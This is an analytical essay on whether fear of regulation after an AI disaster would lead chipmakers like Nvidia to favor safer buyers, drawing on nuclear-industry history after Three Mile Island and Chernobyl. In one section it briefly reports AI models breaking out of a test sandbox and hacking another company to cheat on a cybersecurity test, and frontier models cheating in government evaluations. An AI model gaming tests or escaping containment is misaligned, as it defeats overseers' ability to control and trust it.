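# Would fear of regulation after an AI disaster lead chipmakers to favor safer buyers?

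## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

In October 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible AI developer. Huang called the case hypothetical but said he would, after talking with the customer (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, 2026).

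One reason a chipmaker might turn down such a sale is commercial. If an AI system caused a major disaster and governments responded by restricting AI, AI companies would need fewer chips. Chipmakers would then lose business, perhaps for decades, much as American reactor builders ran short of orders in the years around the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A chipmaker that foresees this has a reason to prefer customers who are unlikely to cause such a disaster. This argument depends on several assumptions.

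### Who makes AI chips and who buys them

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models. Nvidia is the dominant supplier; its rivals include AMD and Google, which designs its own chip, the TPU. Nvidia designs its chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and others. Other firms assemble the chips into systems for data centers; Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) mentions one of them, Wistron of Taiwan. Here, "suppliers" means all the companies that design or make the chips or the machines used to make them. Nvidia is the natural test case because it deals with the customers who want AI chips, whereas TSMC sells mostly to chip designers and ASML to chip factories.

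Very few companies can do any of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts fewer than three suppliers at several critical steps, including chip design and production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors. Both papers treat this concentration as something governments can use to regulate AI. The argument about chipmakers supposes that the companies might use it themselves, by favoring safer buyers.

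The largest buyers are a handful of American technology companies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) puts the expected AI investment of Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft at up to $320 billion in 2025. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a projection of more than $700 billion in AI infrastructure spending by leading US companies in 2026. Those sums pay for buildings and power as well as chips. Some of the buyers are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Others are cloud companies that rent computing power to frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the company that buys the chips is not always the one whose model might cause the disaster.

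### What favoring a safer buyer could mean

A safer buyer is a chip customer whose conduct makes it less likely than its rivals to cause a major AI disaster. Buyer screening means using safety to decide who gets chips, how many, how soon or on what terms. Chang asked about refusal, the bluntest form of screening. Refusing a buyer accomplishes little if the buyer can get the computing power from a rival supplier or a cloud company, a problem called substitution.

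A supplier could also keep every customer but deliver to safer buyers first. Delivery order matters when chips are scarce, and in May 2026 CNAS described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an old worry that OpenAI may be reluctant to talk about AI risk for fear of angering Nvidia and endangering its chip allocation. That is speculation, but if it is right, Nvidia's control over chip allocation already influences OpenAI, and currently discourages it from speaking openly about safety.

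The supplier could also offer a discount to developers that pass an outside safety audit, or write safety requirements into its sales contracts. *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'* (Gordon, 2023) reports a similar proposal from Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI lab DeepMind. He wanted every buyer of Nvidia chips to commit, at a minimum, to the promises that seven AI companies had just made at the White House, which included rigorous testing of models before release. Suleyman wanted the US government to impose this requirement, but in principle Nvidia could put the same terms in its own sales agreements.

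A chipmaker might do any of this for reasons other than fear of backlash. Export law is the motive most easily confused with safety, because it already makes chipmakers vet their customers. In September 2022 Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the US government had barred them from selling their most advanced chips to Chinese companies. In 2025 Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and the tighter vetting left more than half of its previous customers in the region without clearance, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026). So Nvidia can vet buyers on a large scale, but the list presumably sorts them by where the chips might end up, and an approved customer could still train its models recklessly.

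A firm that fears liability is worried about having to pay for the harm, whereas backlash can cost a chipmaker sales even if no court ever holds it responsible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes to use the fear of liability by requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, so that insurers enforce minimum precautions. An executive might also turn away a reckless buyer at a loss for ethical reasons, but the backlash argument doesn't require this. Most of its appeal is that it is supposed to influence even a supplier that cares only about profit.

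### Who has made the case

Many people argue that an AI disaster would lead to regulation that sets AI back. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary that Just Security ran in full, is among the clearest statements of this view. It compares AI to nuclear power, which more than half of Americans supported expanding in the early 1970s but nearly two-thirds opposed by 1984, five years after Three Mile Island. It also cites a statistical association between the accident and a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. Most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI, so the commentary argues that a large AI incident in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could turn them firmly against the technology and build support for "overly burdensome regulation" that stalls it.

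Others also expect AI disasters to lead to regulation. The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that an AI disaster, like a nuclear accident, would give the public and the press an industry to blame. Some readers had pointed out that the COVID pandemic led to no comparable crackdown, and the post replies that a pandemic is a natural event. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025) allows for a slower path, in which a series of smaller failures ends in public outcry, as Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety led to a new federal agency.

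None of these sources applies the point to chipmakers. The CNAS commentary addresses policymakers and recommends that the government keep the expertise in its AI Safety Institute, set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, and agree with industry in advance on how to respond to a crisis. It expects private action alone to fall short. Egan and colleagues, who repeat the nuclear analogy, go further and write that the private sector lacks the commercial incentives to manage these risks to the national interest. These writers firmly believe in the backlash but do not conclude that companies will guard against it, so if the chipmaker argument is sound, they have missed an incentive.

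Economic models come somewhat closer to this argument. In *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), AI companies choose between careful development and faster, reckless development. In the first version of the model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. The paper then assumes that a disaster hurts every company, because it "may cause a government backlash and an AI winter". Under that assumption, private regulators can deter reckless companies more easily, but disasters also become more likely, so society needs reckless companies to change course in more cases. In this model, then, a shared fear of backlash helps regulators but does not replace them. The players are developers, and the model includes no chip supplier.

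No one appears to have set out the backlash argument for chipmakers in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. The essay *Nvidia doesn't just sell shovels* criticizes writing on AI governance for tending to treat Nvidia as a passive object of regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) follows profit motives along a supply chain, from the provider of a model to the firms that use it, but there the provider invests in safety because its customers will pay higher access fees for a safer model, not because it fears regulation.

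### The five links

1. A major AI disaster is likely enough to matter.
2. The disaster would bring regulatory backlash.
3. The backlash would cut chip sales.
4. Favoring safer buyers would make the disaster less likely.
5. The supplier would keep enough of the benefit, soon enough, to justify the cost.

The best recent evidence on the likelihood of a disaster is a near miss that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, and CNAS called the episode a warning shot. For the argument to work, a disaster must also be bad enough to change the law, yet leave behind a functioning government to write the rules and a chip market that those rules could shrink. A supplier that expected human extinction would have strong reasons for caution, but fear of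 losing sales to regulation would not be one of them.

Regulatory backlash means restrictions that would not otherwise have come, or not as soon. The definition leaves out the many restrictions that are coming anyway, because a chipmaker cannot avoid those by preventing a disaster. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, and two prominent members of Congress have called for a national moratorium on building data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Governments might also react to a shock without cracking down. Lawfare, writing about sudden jumps in what AI models can do, warns of "dangerous overreactions" but also of cases in which policymakers would have no choice but to accept the new model's place in society.

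Whether a backlash would reduce chip sales depends on the kind of rule it produces. The state bills that CFR describes range from simple disclosure requirements to moratoriums on new data centers. A developer could meet disclosure requirements and still buy as many chips as before, but a moratorium could reduce its purchases by leaving it nowhere to install more chips.

Screening would reduce the danger only if buyers differ in how safe they are, the supplier can see the difference, and the less safe buyer ends up with less computing power or better habits. The Hugging Face episode suggests that the second condition is hard to meet. OpenAI seems to have learned what its own models had done only about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack in public. Nvidia, which is further removed, would be unlikely to have known sooner. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing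 body, found that every frontier model in its July 2026 evaluations cheated or tried to, so that finding does not help a supplier identify the careful developers.

The argument also depends on how much of the benefit goes to the supplier itself. If Nvidia prevented a disaster by turning away a reckless buyer, AMD and Google would keep their sales too without having given up anything, which economists call free riding. Timing matters just as much, because a firm that counts gains and losses only a few years ahead will put little weight on sales it might lose in the 2030s.

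### The condition as an inequality

These requirements combine into one test. Screening pays if the reduction in the probability of a disaster, times the supplier's discounted demand loss, exceeds the cost of screening:

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > C$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of a major AI disaster within the planning horizon if the supplier ignores safety when it sells, and $p_1$ is the probability if it screens. $C$ is the cost of screening over the same years. $L$ is the demand loss, the business that this one supplier would lose because of the backlash. It belongs in the formula as profit, since a chipmaker that loses a sale also saves the cost of making the chip, and later losses count for less than early ones:

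$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{D_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

$D_t$ is the profit the supplier would expect to lose in year $t$ if a disaster happened, $r$ is its discount rate, and $T$ is its planning horizon in years.

The left side of the test is a product, so the argument fails if any factor is zero. If screening does not change what buyers do, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are equal and the size of the demand loss is irrelevant. If the rules do not affect chip purchases, $L$ is zero however likely the disaster is. But the supplier does not have to think a disaster is probable. Huang considers the present level of concern unwarranted, and even on his view the inequality could hold for Nvidia if the loss is very large and screening is cheap.

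During a shortage, a supplier may lose little besides goodwill by screening buyers, because a chip that one customer does not get goes to the next in line. Moving a buyer down the queue costs the supplier less than refusing it outright, but it probably also does less to prevent a disaster and the regulation that might follow.

Even a supplier that passes the test might not screen buyers, because the fear of restrictive rules is also a reason to lobby against them or to persuade the public that the danger is small. Huang has urged policymakers not to restrict AI based on scenarios that have not materialized, and Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he has a vested interest in a hopeful picture of AI's future. If a dollar of lobbying protects more future sales than a dollar of screening, a supplier that cares only about profit will lobby.

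## Did Three Mile Island cause the collapse in reactor orders?

American power companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident doesn't explain the collapse in orders very well, although it did hurt the plants they were still building. The backlash argument relies heavily on the nuclear comparison because the accident and the collapse came close together. If the accident did cause the collapse, reactor manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to worry about careless customers.

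### The accident

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, equipment failures in its second reactor raised the pressure in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed, and cooling water drained away for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators thought the system was filling up with water and cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core overheated.

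In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) expected the escaped radiation to cause either no cancer deaths or too few to detect. One projection was 0.7 deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. The commission found that the most serious health effect was short-lived mental stress. It estimated that the financial damage was much larger, between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, and more if it could not.

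The accident may have killed nobody, but it led to a presidential inquiry and new safety rules. The timing probably made the public reaction worse, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened in more than 600 theaters twelve days earlier. Walker (2004) describes the film's release in *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

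### Orders before and after 1979

A year after the accident, Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that orders for new reactors had fallen from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979. The official figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* are nearly identical, but list 42 orders for 1973. Walker counts 44 for that year. The sources presumably date orders differently, but all show the same collapse.

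| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
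| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Reactor orders fell by 95 percent between 1973 and 1978, and more than half of that drop came in 1975. From 1975 to 1978 utilities ordered 13 reactors and canceled 37, so reactor makers had been losing business for four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The energy researchers Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey have made the fullest case against blaming the accident. In *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013), they find that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The official series gives a similar share, with 53 of 124 cancellations by the end of 1978. An earlier and longer version, Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), adds that utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, a total of 41 in the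 official figures.

Some of those 41 orders were still active in March 1979, so the accident could have contributed to their cancellation. The fall in new orders is stronger evidence than this second fact, because an accident in 1979 cannot explain why utilities bought only four reactors in 1975.

### Why utilities stopped ordering

The boom had depended partly on prices that the makers could not sustain. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Walker recounts that the plan worked, with utilities committing to 68 reactors from 1966 to 1968, compared with 22 in the previous eleven years. The makers were soon selling designs of up to 1,100 megawatts, although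 the industry had operated only reactors of 200 megawatts or less.

Utilities bought so many reactors because they expected electricity demand to keep growing by about 7 percent a year, as it had since around 1960. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth dropped to about 3 percent. By 1980, according to Time, a plant took an average of twelve years to build. Over twelve years, demand more than doubles at 7 percent annual growth but rises by only about 43 percent at 3 percent. Many of the reactors on order were meant to meet demand that did not materialize.

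Utilities soon had far more capacity than they needed. They normally try to keep 15 to 20 percent more than their customers use at the yearly peak. That margin reached 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and it stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984, according to industry figures that Koomey and Hultman collected. A utility with that much spare capacity has little reason to order another reactor, even if it considers reactors safe.

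Borrowing also became expensive. Nuclear plants cost more to build than coal plants, so high interest rates hurt them more, and US rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. The peak coincided with the aftermath of the accident, so their effects are hard to separate. But the financial trouble had started well before the accident. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 nuclear projects they had announced or begun, and canceled another nine.

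Reactors were also getting more expensive. Time reported in 1980 that the cost of building one had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter government rules, and that construction took five years longer than in 1970. Koomey and Hultman also blame the builders, who started many reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design finished. They note that costs and delays grew in France, Germany and Britain as well, without a comparable accident. France kept building anyway, with 31 reactors under construction in 1980, so rising costs alone do not stop a nuclear program that a government is determined to continue.

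Some of the tighter rules came from political opposition that began before the accident. In 1971 opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, won a court case over how thoroughly the government had to study a plant's environmental effects, and the ruling applied to every reactor under construction or awaiting a license. Forbes wrote in 1975 that the antinuclear movement had "certainly slowed the expansion of nuclear power." Regulation did contribute to the collapse in orders, but much of it was not a response to a disaster, so preventing an accident would not have spared the reactor makers those costs.

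A 1978 law made recovery harder by opening power generation to independent companies. Peter Bradford, whom Koomey and Hultman quote, argues that this law is what ended reactor construction, because investors had to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to their customers.

People in the industry could see nuclear power's prospects shrinking before the accident. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated and promoted nuclear power, expected more than 1,000 American reactors by the year 2000. Five years later the Department of Energy expected 500 at most and perhaps only 200. In March 1978, a year before the accident, Business Week warned that within ten years the nuclear industry might "collapse altogether."

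### What the accident added

The accident could have made it harder for utilities to finish the reactors they were already building, and it could have discouraged later orders. The evidence for the first effect is much better.

Licensing slowed immediately after the accident. The NRC issued four full-power operating licenses in 1978, none in 1979 and two in 1980, according to the Energy Information Administration. It issued 13 construction permits in 1978, two in 1979 and none from 1980 through 2003, when the series ends. Without the accident, the permits would still have stopped eventually, because utilities had ordered so few reactors since 1974, but probably not so abruptly.

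American reactors also produced 9 percent less electricity in 1980 than in 1978, although there was one more of them. New safety requirements were probably part of the reason. Three plants had to close in early 1980 because they failed to meet those requirements. The NRC let 15 others keep running because their owners said they could not get the necessary equipment in time. The companies that made this equipment gained business from the new rules.

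The rules also changed how utilities ran their plants. Before the accident, a reactor operator needed a high-school education, two years' experience in a power plant and a score of 70 percent on the licensing exam, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*. The article finds that federal policy shifted between 1979 and 1985 from promoting nuclear power to setting stricter safety standards, and concludes that the accident reformed the industry rather than undermining it. CNAS, by contrast, argues that the accident turned the country against nuclear power and caused construction to decline.

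There is suggestive evidence that the accident delayed plants already under construction. Koomey and Hultman find that the quickest reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. The shortest construction time rose for reactors begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. They suggest that these reactors were far enough along in 1979 for new rules to force expensive changes, whereas builders could still change the plans for later ones. They also acknowledge that overcapacity and high interest rates could have caused some of the delay, since a utility that does not need a plant yet may be happy to build it slowly.

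Five utilities dropped plans for nine reactors in the year after the accident. But most of the reactors already under construction were finished. The Kemeny Commission counted 92 plants with construction permits in late 1979, and according to the official series, the NRC gave full-power licenses to 51 reactors from 1980 onward. The number of operable reactors in the United States rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 at the end of 1990.

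The accident's effect on later orders is harder to judge. Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together mattered more than the accident. But they count the public's loss of trust in the nuclear industry as a separate cause, while describing the accident as a pivotal event in that loss. They separate it because they are testing a narrower claim, that the safety rules after Three Mile Island ruined the industry. If we count the loss of trust as an effect of the accident, their conclusion looks less secure, though slow demand and overcapacity would still account for most of the missing orders in the early 1980s.

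### How investors reacted

Share prices offer another way to measure the damage, because investors had to decide within days what the accident would cost. An event study compares a share's actual return with the return one would expect from the movement of the whole market:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

$R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares in period $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the market. Researchers use data from before the event to estimate $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, which describe how the shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return, $AR_{it}$, is the part of $R_{it}$ that the market does not explain.

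*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) applied this method to 83 electric utilities. Five weeks after the accident, their shares had lost an average of 4 percent relative to the market, according to the summary in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005). The loss was 6.6 percent for utilities with at least 20 percent of their capacity in nuclear power, and 6.9 percent for those whose reactors came from Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the damaged reactor.

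A second study from 1983, by Hill and Schneeweis, used monthly returns for 34 utilities with nuclear plants and 30 without. Only the nuclear group had significant losses in the month of the accident and the month after, according to *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy Stocks Worldwide* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012). The same paper describes a study of utility bonds by Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, which found that investors demanded higher interest from all electric utilities after the accident, especially those with reactors. More expensive borrowing would discourage a utility from ordering a reactor even without new government rules.

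*An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) reached a different conclusion. It covered weekly returns for 60 weeks before and after the accident and found a negligible effect on utilities other than General Public Utilities, the plant's owner. The owner's weekly abnormal losses added up to 121.6 percent after a year (a sum of weekly figures can exceed 100). When Chen and colleagues adjusted for changes in risk and for patterns in the errors, even that loss was no longer statistically significant.

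That last result makes the whole test look weak. General Public Utilities had cut its dividend and told shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help. A method that cannot detect the damage to that company is unlikely to detect a loss of 4 to 7 percent at the others. More usefully, Chen and colleagues found that the volatility of utility shares nearly doubled after the accident, for companies with and without reactors, while the volatility of the market as a whole barely changed. Nuclear safety was therefore almost certainly not the only problem affecting the electricity business as a whole.

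All of these studies measure losses to the buyers of reactors. A loss of 4 to 7 percent is noticeable but modest, and it is weak evidence of how much a supplier stood to lose. The closest thing to a supplier study is Davidson and Thornton (1985), *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, which found no significant loss to shareholders of companies in the group that insured nuclear plants. Reactor makers' share prices would also be hard to interpret, since General Electric and Westinghouse sold many other things.

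### What happened to the reactor makers

Four American companies sold most of the country's reactors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. By early 1980, Time reported, Westinghouse had built 25 of the 72 licensed reactors and still had orders for 69, 24 of them for plants abroad. The orders were up to ten years old. General Electric had received no orders since 1975. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built nine reactors including the two at Three Mile Island, had no new orders.

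No manufacturer received a new American reactor order after 1978, so Babcock & Wilcox, which made the damaged reactor, could not do worse than its rivals in new orders. General Electric had stopped receiving American orders more than three years before the accident, and Westinghouse's advantage was a backlog of earlier orders. Investors marked down utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors by only 0.3 percentage points more than other heavily nuclear utilities. This comparison is rough because the two groups overlap and may differ in other ways, but it suggests that investors blamed nuclear power in general far more than they blamed one manufacturer.

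That part of the history fits the premise of the chipmaker argument, that a disaster at one customer would hurt every supplier. But it gives less reason to expect caution to be rewarded, because a reactor maker with an excellent safety record would also have been hurt and would have found no new American orders to win from Babcock & Wilcox.

Some reactor makers' businesses survived, even though no company started building a new American reactor from 1977 until 2013. The Swiss-Swedish group ABB bought Combustion Engineering in 1990, and the reactor business became part of Westinghouse a decade later. Westinghouse now belongs to the investment company Brookfield and the uranium producer Cameco. In October 2025 the US government announced an $80 billion partnership with Westinghouse to build new reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*.

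### The warning from Davis-Besse

Babcock & Wilcox had a chance to prevent the accident at almost no cost. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators misread the water level and interfered with the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do eighteen months later. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident did no serious harm.

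Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and urged the company to give operators clear instructions. No instructions went out. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks" and that the company could have prevented the accident by acting on it.

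There were other warnings before the accident. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, but the company neither told its customers nor stressed the problem in its own training program. In April 1978 it received a report from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, who raised a similar concern about how operators would read the instruments. It took nine months to answer and never passed the concern on to its other customers. An NRC official had pointed out the danger in January 1978, but the agency did not notify the utilities either.

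The case is some evidence against the view that suppliers will guard against a disaster because it would ruin their market. Babcock & Wilcox only had to send a letter, without refusing a sale or losing a customer. The cost $C$ in the inequality was close to zero, so even a small reduction in the chance of an accident would have justified sending it.

The Kemeny Commission describes a failure of communication, in which engineers raised safety problems and nobody made sure they were resolved, rather than a company that weighed the risk and decided to accept it. The commission also thought that years of operation without harm to the public had turned the belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction. A company with that conviction would put the probability of a serious accident near zero and see no commercial reason to hurry to fix safety problems. The commercial incentive to prevent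 an accident may have existed in theory, but nobody in a position to act seems to have felt it.

### How much the accident explains, and whether chipmakers are in the same position

Annual reactor orders fell from a peak of 42 to 2 in 1978, the year before the accident, and later to zero. The accident therefore explains at most the drop from 2 to zero, some of the later cancellations and some of the long wait for new orders.

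Utilities canceled 37 reactors in the four years before 1979 and 48 from 1979 to 1982. A rough estimate is that the accident led to 11 more cancellations, assuming the earlier rate would have continued without it. That could be too high, because interest rates peaked in the same years. It could also be too low, because utilities had already dropped many of their weakest projects by 1979 and might have canceled fewer reactors if the accident hadn't happened.

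The largest unknown is how much the accident prolonged the wait for new orders. Even without it, few utilities would have ordered reactors before the mid-1980s, because they had so much spare capacity. The accident may have mattered more after that. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, calls it a major setback but attributes the gap in construction largely to cheaper gas power and to memories of delays in the 1970s and 1980s. New safety rules had caused some of those delays, so the economic explanation includes part of the accident's effect.

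The 72 percent decline in worldwide reactor construction that CNAS associates with the accident calls for the same caution, because construction follows orders by several years. In the United States, at least, some of the drop in construction after 1979 must reflect reactors that utilities did not order between 1975 and 1978.

American reactor makers would have sold very little even without the accident, so the accident could not have reduced their new orders by much. Nvidia, by contrast, has more demand than the industry can meet. An AI disaster today would be more like a reactor accident in 1972, when utilities ordered 38 reactors, and we can't learn from Three Mile Island how such an accident would have affected orders. Demand might fall much further because there is more of it to lose, or eager buyers might keep ordering despite the new rules.

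A reactor needs fuel and repairs for decades, so its maker can earn money from existing plants after new orders stop. A chipmaker relies much more on selling the next generation of chips, so a freeze on purchases would hurt it sooner. But a chipmaker that loses one kind of AI customer can sell the same chip to another, whereas only power companies have much use for a large reactor.

The biggest difference between Babcock & Wilcox and Nvidia is probably responsibility. Babcock & Wilcox supplied the system that failed, knew that its valves had stuck before, and had engineers who understood what operators were getting wrong. Nvidia's chips do the same calculations for a careful developer as for a reckless one, and Nvidia gets no comparable reports about what its customers' models do. It is more like a company that sold the plant its steel. Such a company would lose business if utilities stopped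 building reactors, but it could not have known that the operators needed better instructions about the emergency pumps.

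## What happened to suppliers after other disasters?

After most disasters that people compare with an AI catastrophe, suppliers either lost no business or recovered within a few months or a couple of years. Nuclear power is the main exception. Reactor builders probably lost orders for decades in some countries because of Chernobyl, and uranium miners needed more than ten years to recover from Fukushima. Anyone who bases the chipmaker argument on Three Mile Island is therefore generalizing from an unusually vulnerable industry.

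The table covers seven cases. The suppliers are companies that sold the operator something essential, such as reactors and uranium for power companies, drilling rigs for BP, or engines and fuselages for Boeing.

| Disaster | Who took the blame | Rules that followed | Suppliers' loss | How long it lasted | Had suppliers tried to influence buyers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet designers and operators, then nuclear power in general | Italy closed its reactors; several countries stopped building | New construction down by perhaps half, on a shaky estimate | About 9 years in China, more than 20 in Germany | No; the Soviet state was both supplier and buyer |
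| Fukushima, 2011 | The plant's owner and its regulators | German shutdowns, long closures in Japan, safety upgrades elsewhere | Uranium price down 74 percent by 2016 | More than 10 years for uranium | No sign of it |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Union Carbide | Disclosure law in the US, environmental law in India | None visible across the industry | No lasting loss | Yes; Union Carbide inspected the plant in 1982 |
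| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP, then two of its contractors | Temporary ban on deepwater drilling, then stricter rules | Most deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico stopped | About 9 months, then a gradual recovery | Yes; Halliburton warned BP about the cement |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Boeing | 20-month grounding, stricter certification | $1.4 billion in cash flow at General Electric in 2019; heavy losses at the fuselage maker | About 2 years, longer for the fuselage maker | No sign of it |
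| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise | One company lost its permits | None visible across the industry | No lasting loss | No sign of it |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Disputed | Limits on US research funding in 2025 | None visible | No lasting loss | Yes; makers of synthetic DNA screened orders |

### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. About 115,000 people had to leave their homes in the following weeks, and radioactive material fell on large parts of Europe.

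Western reactor makers had good reason to say their reactors were different. In most Western reactors the nuclear reaction slows down when the cooling water boils away, but in the Chernobyl type it speeds up. The Soviet builders had also left out a containment building, which would have doubled the cost. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction, but nobody corrected the fault.

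Many countries stopped building reactors anyway, including countries that had never used the Soviet design. The most detailed attempt to measure the effect is by Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, which covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. An earlier version, Csereklyei's *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013), gives the main equation:

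$$\log S_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log S_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 \log E_{i,t-1} + \beta_3 LUC_{it} + \beta_4 TMI_{it} + \beta_5 CHER_{it} + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$S_{it}$ is the capacity of the reactors that country $i$ began to build in year $t$, and $E$ is its energy consumption. The three accident variables stand for Lucens (a Swiss accident in 1969), Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Each equals 1 in years when that accident might still have been affecting the country and 0 otherwise. $\mu_i$ accounts for lasting differences between countries, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term.

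The coefficient for Three Mile Island is -0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, so Csereklyei concludes that the accident had no worldwide effect. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the worldwide decline in construction that CNAS associates with the accident. The coefficient for Chernobyl is -0.82 and highly significant. Csereklyei takes this to mean that countries would have started 82 percent more capacity each year without the accident, but in a logarithmic model, a coefficient of -0.82 implies a fall of about 56 percent. If the equation allows for a steady downward trend over time, the coefficient shrinks to -0.54, a fall of about 42 percent.

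Neither percentage is very reliable. In more than half of the observations the country started no reactor, so the coefficient depends heavily on whether countries built anything, and less on how much they built. Csereklyei also chose how long each accident's effect lasted in each country by trying 30,504 combinations and keeping the one that fitted best, which makes an effect look more certain than it is. Some of the chosen periods are absurd, as Csereklyei admits in the working paper. For example, Lucens appears to have held back Chinese reactors until 2004. But the same procedure found no worldwide harm from Lucens or Three Mile Island, so it doesn't produce a negative effect for every accident.

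The differences between countries are more informative, and distance from Chernobyl doesn't explain them. The estimated effect of the accident ended in 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea, but continued in Germany, Belgium and Canada until at least 2009, when the data end. Japan shows no negative effect. France appears to have had one of the largest negative effects, but it already got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s and had little room for more reactors.

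The equation attributes a very large and lasting decline in the United States to Three Mile Island, but it does not account for the earlier collapse in orders.

Reactor construction slumped worldwide for a long time after Chernobyl. Builders started at least ten reactors in 1990 but fewer than ten in every year from 1991 to 2006, according to figures in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear construction builds up*. The accident was not the only reason, since cheap gas plants spread in the same years and energy use fell sharply in the former Soviet bloc. Even so, Chernobyl is better evidence than Three Mile Island that a disaster can hurt suppliers who had nothing to do with it.

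### Fukushima

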